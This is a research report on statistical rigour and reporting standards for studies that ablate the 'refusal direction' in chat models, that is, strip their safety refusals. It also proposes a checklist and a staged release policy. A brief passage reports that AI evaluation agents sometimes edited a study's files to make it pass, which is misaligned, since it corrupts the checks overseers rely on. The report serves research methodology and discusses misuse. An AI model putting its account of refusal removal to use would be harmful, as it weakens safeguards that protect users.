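By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The first two cases would meet that standard, but the last two wouldn't. The third is the case we would expect if the models' refusals were unrelated, and the real overlap is probably larger. Young's paper gives only the totals, so readers can't use it to run the paired test.

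A paired test would also compare only these two edited copies. It wouldn't show whether StableLM would still refuse more often than Qwen if Young edited both models again, and it wouldn't correct for errors from his phrase list, which may have counted many of Qwen's answers as refusals.

### Whether repeat runs would have cost too much

Young acknowledges that his main results come from single runs because of the computing time required. A full set of ability tests on one 7-billion-parameter model takes 4 to 6 hours on a graphics processor. He estimates that three runs of 16 models with four tools would take more than 1,500 hours. At his rate of 4 to 6 hours each, those $16\times4\times3 = 192$ evaluations would take only 768 to 1,152 hours. Larger models take longer, which may explain some of the gap.

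The estimate also covers far more work than he reports. He gives ability scores for 11 edited models, and testing two more runs of each would have taken roughly 88 to 132 hours. The eight edits behind the refusal counts took 7.2 hours in total, so two more runs of each would have added only about 14.5 hours. Time is a good reason not to repeat the full design three times, but it doesn't explain why he repeated none of the refusal results.

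Young also argues that his largest effects are too big to be noise. His example is Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 52.08% on school mathematics problems after one tool edited it and 72.40% after another did. The 95% margins on those scores are 2.7 and 2.4 points, far smaller than the 20.32-point gap.

Those margins show how much the scores might change with a different set of questions if the edited models stayed the same. But one of the tools uses a random search, and another seed would probably have produced a different edited model with a different score. The margins don't include that variation, so they can show that the two edited copies differ but not that the two tools usually produce different results on Yi.

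The argument may still be right, depending on how much the search varies. The choice of questions gives the gap a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap would stop being significant only if the total standard error exceeded 10.4 points. If only the search varied between runs, its scores would need a standard deviation of about 10 points to reach that total. That seems unlikely, although Young's single run can't rule it out.

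The argument is weaker for smaller effects. The same search-based tool lowered DeepSeek-7B's mathematics score by 4.47 points, or 2.3 standard errors if the choice of questions is the only source of variation. If the search added a standard deviation of just 2 points, the drop would be 1.6 standard errors and no longer significant.

### How much circuits change when the data change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) is the most detailed study of this kind of variation in interpretability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit like those in Mahale's study as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with another sample.

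Méloux and colleagues used three small models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version. The three simple tasks were to identify the right name in a sentence, make a verb agree with its noun, and complete a date range with a later year. For each model and task, they made 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts.

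To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of connections that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}.$$

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 15, the index is $15/25 = 0.6$.

| How the data changed | Mean overlap ($J$) | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
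| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. An overlap of 0.561 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. A paper that presents the circuit from one dataset would therefore include many connections that are missing from the circuit found with another sample of the same prompts.

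The instability begins before the search selects any connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs, typically with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. The faster approximations that researchers normally use varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the average.

Surprisingly, bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. Repeated prompts may partly explain the result, since a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts on average. The figure for paraphrases also isn't fully comparable because it covers two tasks instead of three.

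One study recommends calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The study's own average overlap is well below that. It describes the threshold as "a tentative suggestion" and does not derive it. It also notes that its index weights every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its less important connections keep changing.

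### Resampling a refusal direction

The same test is easy to adapt to refusal. A team resamples its harmful and harmless extraction prompts many times and recomputes the direction each time. It then reports how similar the directions are and how often the model still refuses the same test prompts after the team removes each one. If the team normally searches for the best layer, it has to repeat that search for each resample. Otherwise, the test shows only how stable the direction is at one layer.

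*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) applies the geometric half of this test to directions for moral concepts. Across 200 resamples, the mean similarity to the original direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in later layers. The direction for care and harm, probably the closest of these concepts to refusal, was the least stable and passed the 0.8 threshold in 10 of 16 layers.

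A cosine of 0.8 isn't equivalent to a circuit overlap of 0.8, and it may be too low for a study that removes the direction. Suppose refusal depends on a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, but the team removes an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ whose cosine similarity to it is $c$. If an activation extends a distance $a$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, removing $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ leaves

$$a(\hat{\mathbf{r}} - c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}),$$

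which still extends $a(1-c^2)$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the original component remains. With 0.8, 36% remains, and with 0.7, 51%.

Refusal may require more of the component in some models than in others, so the geometry alone can't show whether an estimate is good enough. With the same spread of cosines, the residual refusal rate might range from 1% to 3% in one model and from 2% to 40% in another, yet a single run could easily give 2% for both.

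This test takes little computing time. Arditi and colleagues needed about five minutes to find and select a direction for models with up to 14 billion parameters, so 100 resamples would take a little over eight hours. Their largest models took about an hour each, so 100 resamples would take about four days. A team could save time by storing the activations once and measuring refusal rates for only some of the resampled directions.

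Resampling can't show what would happen with a different kind of prompt. If every harmful prompt in the original set is a blunt one-sentence command, every prompt in every resample will be too. The directions could agree closely and still fail on other kinds of prompts.

### Variation within a model and between models

Repeated runs also help researchers decide whether a difference between models is real. The table shows invented residual refusal rates for one model from each of three families. Each run uses new extraction prompts and a new search seed but the same test prompts.

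| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2% | 18% | 6% | 14% | 10% | 7.3 |
| Family B | 9% | 13% | 10% | 12% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Family C | 38% | 42% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.6 |

A team that stopped after the first run would report that B resists the intervention far more than A, but the second run alone would suggest the opposite. Over four runs, their averages show no sign of a difference, although A's results vary much more from run to run. C keeps far more refusals than A or B in every run, so the extraction prompts or the seed are very unlikely to explain that difference.

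Published results suggest that models of the same kind can vary widely. When Chang and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in their 12 copies of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in training seed, compliance ranged from 80% to 98%. Arditi and colleagues' six edited Llama-2 and Qwen models, tested without system prompts, ranged from 61.0% to 79.9%. The two studies used different tests, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, but each spans 18 or 19 points. A gap of that size between two model families could therefore come from chance differences in training.

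More runs can settle whether A differs from B, but they reveal little about families the team hasn't tested. Suppose a team wants to estimate the average residual refusal rate across all model families. If true rates vary between families with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and results vary between runs on the same model with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, the standard error from $F$ randomly chosen families with $R$ runs each is

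$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{FR}}.$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. With $\sigma_b = 15$ points and $\sigma_w = 5$ points, the results are as follows.

| Families | Runs per family | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 4.1 |

One run on each of six model families gives a better estimate than 100 runs on each of three. But if a team runs every model only once, it can't separate variation between families from variation between runs. A sensible compromise is to test as many families as possible and repeat the experiment on a few of them.

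More sophisticated statistics can't make up for a shortage of model families. With three families, a bootstrap over families can produce only ten different combinations, and on average one resample in nine contains the same family three times. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a model learns to copy names, has a similar problem because its prompts are built from only three or four sentence templates. The researchers resample templates first and then prompts within each template, but they warn that the resulting intervals rest on very few groups, so they also report intervals that ignore the templates.

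Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models, each from a different family, to refuse in three ways: by imitating example replies, by imitating replies that include reasoning about safety, and by preference optimisation. They report one trained model for each of the nine combinations, so any difference within Llama alone could be due to the training seed. The other two families add some evidence that the seed is not the only cause, because in all three families the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. If the most similar pair were random in each family, all three would agree by chance one time in nine.

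## Reporting standards for claims about many models

Researchers who study refusal usually know how many models they tried, how long they searched and which settings failed, but readers often can't find these facts in the paper. Many conferences and journals use checklists to get authors to report such facts. Neither of the two checklists that best fit this research requires a list of attempted models, meaning every model on which a team tried its procedure, whether or not it reported the result.

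### What existing checklists ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions about each paper and rejects papers submitted without it. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that such an answer is typically not grounds for rejection.

Several of the questions bear on cross-model claims. Authors have to say whether their results are likely to generalise as far as they claim, how they chose their settings, and which sources of variation their error bars cover. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. If a model refuses one of 100 prompts, for example, a 95% interval based on the standard error extends below zero.

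The question that comes closest to covering unreported failures is about computing resources. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". A team that tried 17 models and reported 13 could truthfully answer that it had used more computing, without mentioning that four models failed.

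NAACL, a language-processing conference, used a *Reproducibility Checklist* in 2021 that asked researchers for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in experiments such as a search over settings. Readers could tell from that number how extensively a team searched, but not how many models it searched without success.

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) wrote *REFORMS*, a checklist for what they call machine-learning-based science, research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The version published in *Science Advances* (2024) has 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Refusal studies don't fit its scope neatly, because they study the model itself instead of using it to study something else. Some of the items would still improve these studies, such as those that require researchers to name the population their claim is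 about, say where their sample came from, and explain why it represents that population. Few papers on refusal do all three.

Three other items come close to requiring researchers to list every model they tried. Researchers must explain which samples they excluded, describe every model they trained, and say how they selected the models they report. But "samples" means data points, and "models" means the ones researchers train to make predictions. A team studying refusal usually trains no models. It could treat each chat model as a sample and explain which ones it excluded, but the wording doesn't require this.

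There is some evidence that checklists change what authors do. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study by Pineau and colleagues, who found that only about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data. In 2019, when a new checklist recommended including them, more than 75% did. Code sharing may have been becoming more common anyway, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase.

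### Running the code behind 30 studies

A checklist depends on authors answering accurately. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked interpretability research more directly, using AI agents that read a study, run its code, try to reproduce the results and test whether the findings extend to new models or data. The agents record their judgements by answering yes-or-no questions.

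The researchers tried the system on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten by trying to replicate a known finding and ten by investigating open-ended questions. The other ten were code repositories written by human researchers.

| Check | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility failure | Over 90% of projects |
| At least one failure of coherence between claims, plan, code and results | 80% of projects |
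| Checks on whether the code runs and is correct | 60% on average |
| Checks on internal consistency | 27.3% on average |
| Code matches the plan | 23.3% |
| Evidence justifies the conclusions | 23.3% |

These rates can't be applied to published papers, since AI agents produced two thirds of the research. The scoring was also strict, because Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and recorded a pass only if all three runs gave one. If the system wrongly failed a sound study on some check in 10% of runs, and its errors were independent, this rule would raise the false failure rate to $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%.

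The individual problems are more convincing than the rates. One human-written repository was missing the code for two experiments described in the paper. In one of the AI-written studies, the code calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples, and nobody could have found this by reading the report because it didn't mention it. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset.

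Three of the researchers also evaluated the studies by hand, with one researcher per study, and found 87 failures. The agents found 67 of these and 51 that the humans had missed. They agreed with the human judgements more than 80% of the time when they could run the code, but only about 45% of the time when they could only read the report or the code. The agents also made mistakes, and in early runs they sometimes edited a study's files to make the study pass.

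Running the code is unlikely to reveal a model the researchers dropped. For the AI-written studies, Bai and colleagues could compare the code with the original plan. For the human-written repositories, which had no plans, they reconstructed each plan from the finished paper. A model left out of the paper because it failed would also be missing from the reconstructed plan, and probably from the repository. To find it, an evaluator would need a record made before the team had results.

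### A proposed standard

The standard below is this report's own proposal. No conference or journal has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it improves reporting. It applies only to claims about more than one model, and its cost estimates are rough.

| | Item | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State which claim the study makes (existence, procedure, layout, transfer or size) and for which models | Readers take a weak claim for a strong one | A sentence or two |
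| 2 | Fix the rule for including models before testing any | Choosing models by their results | An hour of planning |
| 3 | List every attempted model, its outcome and the reason for any exclusion | Hidden failures | Minutes per model |
| 4 | Count families and developers as well as models | Treating related models as independent evidence | Minutes |
| 5 | Publish the selection rule and the results near its limits | Findings that depend on an arbitrary limit | Little, since the search produces these scores anyway |
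| 6 | Give one result with the same settings in every model, beside the tuned result | Mistaking the product of a long search for an easy effect | One extra test per model |
| 7 | Measure refusal in two ways | Differences that come from the scoring | One extra scoring pass and some reading by hand |
| 8 | Test under two system-prompt conditions | Differences that come from the system prompt | Twice as many tests |
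| 9 | Resample the extraction prompts | A result that depends on one lucky or unlucky draw | Ten extra searches per model |
| 10 | Include a random-direction control | Effects that any disturbance would cause | One or two extra tests per model |
| 11 | Report damage to other abilities | Refusals that end because the model no longer works properly | Up to several hours per model |
| 12 | Release code and per-prompt scores | Mistakes in the analysis | A day or two of tidying |

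An inclusion rule is specific enough if another team could use it to work out the same list of models. "Popular and diverse chat models" is too vague. An example of a specific enough rule is "the newest chat model with 5 to 15 billion parameters from each of these eight developers, if it refuses at least 80% of these 200 prompts."

The list of attempted models needs enough detail for readers to choose the right denominator. Here is an invented example.

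| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Outcome | Counts as an eligible attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 3% | Worked | Yes |
| B | 91% | 7% | Worked | Yes |
| C | 94% | 90% | No candidate had much effect | Yes |
| D | 22% | Not tested | Refused too few prompts to meet the inclusion rule | No |
| E | Not tested | Not tested | Software did not support the model | No |

The procedure worked on two of the three eligible models, A and B. Reporting only those two would wrongly suggest a success rate of 100%, and counting the ineligible models, D and E, as failures would wrongly suggest 40%. Readers can see why both figures are wrong only if the paper includes all five rows.

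A team reporting a result with fixed settings has to choose those settings without using the models it tests them on. It can leave out each model family in turn, pick the settings that work best on the others, and apply them unchanged to the family it left out. If this works nearly as well as a separate search in each model, the direction is easy to find across families. If it doesn't, the separate searches still show that a direction exists.

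The random-direction control is easier to pass than it looks, because removing a random direction is almost no intervention at all. Activations in Llama-3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction in that space is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Removing the random direction therefore leaves more than 99.9% of the component along the refusal direction, and probably disturbs little else. A harder control is to remove the difference in means between two sets of harmless prompts, such as questions about cooking and questions about history. Activations vary along that direction, so removing it should disturb the model more. Teams could report both controls, since the random one takes little extra work.

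Ten resamples of the extraction prompts are enough to find most serious instability. If a procedure fails on one draw of prompts in five, the chance of at least one failure in ten draws is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. With three draws it is only 49%. The team should report the lowest and highest residual refusal rates as well as the average, because a single summary such as the sensitivity ratio can hide the rates on individual draws.

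Readers can use per-prompt scores to run paired tests and to recalculate the results with particular categories of request left out, neither of which is possible with the totals that most papers print.

### A minimum version for small teams

A student with one graphics card can't do all of this for ten models. A reasonable minimum is to state the claim, list every attempted model, describe the selection rule, run one control with an unrelated direction, and read 50 replies from each edited model. Reading the replies checks the automatic scoring and would also reveal a model that had stopped making sense. At 30 seconds per reply, three models would take 75 minutes.

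A team that stops at the minimum can make an existence claim about the models it tested. Stronger claims need more.

| Claim | Items needed beyond the minimum |
|---|---|
| Existence | None |
| Procedure | 2, 4 and 9 |
| Layout | 4, 9 and the full version of 5 |
| Transfer | 2, 4 and a control for every pair of models |
| Size | 4, 7, 8 and 9 |

A team that claims a direction is easy to find also needs to report the result with fixed settings (item 6). Damage to other abilities matters whenever a team concludes that an intervention affects little besides refusal.

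### Applying the standard to a 2024 paper

The table below applies the standard to the paper by Arditi and colleagues. "Partly reported" means the information covers only some of the models or only part of the item. The marks cover the paper and its appendices but not the public code, which may contain more.

| Item | Mark | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Reported | The abstract limits the claim to 13 models, and the discussion calls it an existence proof, though the title has no such limit |
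| 2. Inclusion rule | Partly reported | Popular, diverse, open-weight models with safety training, but no exact rule |
| 3. Attempted models | Not reported | The 13 models, with no statement on whether the team tried others |
| 4. Families | Reported | Five families, with sizes and type of training |
| 5. Selection rule | Partly reported | The full rule and every winner's scores, but the other candidates' scores for only one model |
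| 6. Fixed settings | Not reported | A separate search in each model |
| 7. Two refusal measures | Reported | Phrase matching and a safety classifier for all 13 models |
| 8. Two system-prompt conditions | Partly reported | Six of the 13 models |
| 9. Resampled prompts | Not reported | One set of extraction prompts |
| 10. Random direction | Not reported | A random control only in a separate experiment on adversarial suffixes, strings added to a prompt to prevent a refusal |
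| 11. Other abilities | Reported | Six ability tests on all 13 models, along with measures of how well they predict text |
| 12. Code and scores | Partly reported | A link to the code, but only total scores |

The paper reports four of the 12 items, partly reports four and omits four. These counts shouldn't be read as a score, because the researchers made an existence claim and most of the missing items matter only for stronger claims. The standard didn't exist when they chose their direction, so it couldn't have influenced that choice, and they reported more on several items than later papers have.

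Only one of the four missing items, the random-direction control, bears directly on whether the 13 directions exist. Other results largely make up for its absence. Adding the directions caused refusals, which a crude disturbance would be unlikely to do, and removing them had little effect on most other abilities. Leung's later replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B included a random control, and removing the random vector changed nothing.

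The tests of other abilities show why it helps to report every model. The main text has a table with only the largest model from each family, and none of those five lost more than 0.7 points on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The appendix covers all 13 models, including Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points. The main text mentions Qwen 7B as an exception, but a reader who saw only the table would think the edit didn't harm any model's mathematics. The appendix also shows that TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

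The missing items matter more when others cite the paper as evidence that one procedure works on chat models in general. The easiest improvement would have been a sentence saying whether the team tried any other models. If it tried none, saying so would have removed any doubt about unreported failures.

### Wording for replications

Researchers often write that a finding "replicates" or "fails to replicate" without saying which claim they tested. They can adapt the three statements below, which use invented numbers. Each includes the claim tested, the denominator and the questions the result doesn't answer.

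A strong replication uses the original procedure unchanged on families that the original study didn't include:

> We registered the procedure and the models before testing. The procedure reduced refusals to below 10% in all eight eligible models, one from each of eight new families, on both refusal measures, with and without a system prompt. Control directions had no such effect. This supports the claim that the procedure works on chat models of this size, though eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

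A limited replication is one in which the result holds only for some models or under some conditions:

> The procedure worked on six of nine eligible models, and all three failures were in the same family. With default system prompts, it worked on only four. We confirm that a refusal direction exists in six models, but not that the procedure works across families.

For a failed replication, the team has to show that its own code works:

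> Model M refused 92% of harmful prompts before the intervention and 88% afterwards. The same code reduced refusals from 95% to 3% in a model from the original study. M also refused more than 80% of the prompts under two other implementations that remove a single direction. These results are evidence against the claim that the procedure works on every model, but they do not show that M has no refusal direction.

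A team should report a model as "not tested" if the software didn't run or the model rarely refused to begin with, because neither outcome is a failed replication.

### Computing time

The obvious objection to these repeats is the computing time they need. Ten resamples would take 7.5 hours for Arditi and colleagues' nine models with up to 14 billion parameters and 40 hours for their four larger ones, based on the search times they report, plus the time to test the resulting directions. The larger models also needed four graphics processors instead of one.

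A team could resample only the smaller models and disclose this, which would cut the search time by 84%. The ability tests are harder to shorten. Young estimates that running the full set on 13 models would take more than 50 hours, even if none had more than 7 billion parameters. A fair compromise would be to test every model on one or two abilities and a few models on the full set.

Conferences can't expect volunteer reviewers to rerun every paper, but a reviewer can read a table of attempted models in a minute. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human evaluators spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than 3.35 hours on a human-written one. The study's agents took about an hour on the human-written projects.

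### Exploratory work

Another objection is that more paperwork would discourage people from trying things out and posting what they find. Kapoor and colleagues accept that another set of standards might seem burdensome. They removed items that would apply to few studies and let authors and referees decide which of the rest are relevant. People can also apply a checklist too rigidly. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, a 2024 study of an AI tool that checked authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist, reports that over 70% of surveyed authors found the tool useful. But of the 52 who described problems, 14 said it was too strict.

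The proposed standard does not cover exploratory work on a single model. Someone who posts that an intervention worked on one new model needs only to describe what they did. The requirements begin when they write that it works on "language models" or on a whole model family. By then they have tried several models, so the only extra work is keeping notes along the way.

A more awkward problem is that teams can benefit from leaving failures off the list. A team that admits to four failures looks worse than one that conceals them, and reviewers usually can't detect the concealment. NeurIPS has the same problem with limitations, and it instructs reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about them, which probably helps a little. The list may still discourage concealment. At present, a team can hide a failed model by not mentioning it, but omitting it from a list headed "all attempted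 models" would be a false statement, which most researchers would be far more reluctant to make.

### Registering a search in advance

Researchers can register how they will search without predicting what they will find. A useful registration names the models or the rule for choosing them, the range of settings, the largest number of candidates the team will try, the test prompts, and the refusal rate that will count as success. A dated file in a public repository is enough.

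The team can explore freely beforehand on a few models that it will leave out of its count, much as Chang and colleagues did before they registered where they would measure activations.

Some adjustments are hard to foresee. Arditi and colleagues' search relied on the words with which each model family typically opens a refusal. A team can't list those words for a model it has never run, but it can register how it will identify them. If the plan proves unworkable, the team can change it, as long as it dates the change and reports what happened under the original plan. Registration doesn't improve a poor search, and a team that registers a narrow range of settings may miss directions that a freer search would find. In that case, the paper should also report the exploratory result and label it as exploratory.

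### Whether failure reports help people remove safeguards

The most serious objection is that a detailed record of what failed and what worked would help people remove safety training from new models. Arditi and colleagues considered a similar concern about their method, which they estimated could be applied to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They judged that it didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because further training could already remove refusals. But they added that the risk of misuse could become significant as models become more capable, so their judgement about the models of 2024 may not hold for much stronger ones.

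NeurIPS asks authors to discuss possible misuse and suggests safeguards such as controlled access to risky models. For refusal studies, it is probably best to publish outcomes without the modified weights or the settings that worked.

| Material | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Attempted models, outcomes and reasons for exclusion | Everyone |
| Number of candidates tried, and how many passed each limit | Everyone |
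| Per-prompt scores and the code that analyses them | Everyone |
| Code that carries out the intervention | Reviewers and an independent tester |
| Settings that worked in each model | Reviewers and an independent tester |
| Full replies to harmful requests | Reviewers and an independent tester |
| Modified weights | Nobody outside the team |

Readers can judge most cross-model claims from the first three rows. They can calculate the success rate among attempted models, see whether failures cluster in one family, and find out how much searching each success took. The main exception is the layout claim, because its finding is the location of the direction. For new models, a team could give only a broad range, such as the middle third of the layers, which would be enough to test a rough version of the claim. Withholding an older model's details makes little sense if others have already published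 them.

This restriction prevents outsiders from rerunning the experiment. Bai and colleagues' agents were far less reliable when they couldn't run code, and the same is probably true of human readers. Someone independent therefore needs access, and a promise to share on request isn't enough. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not. A third party, such as a journal or research institute, should hold the restricted material from the day of publication.

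Even a bare list of outcomes shows which models lose their refusals most easily. This probably doesn't help someone choosing a model to misuse very much, because hobbyists already test popular models soon after release and post the results. A team that tests a new and unusually capable model could tell the developer before publishing. Early warning would help less than it does with ordinary software, which a company can patch, because a developer can't change weights that people have already downloaded. The warning would mostly help with the next release.
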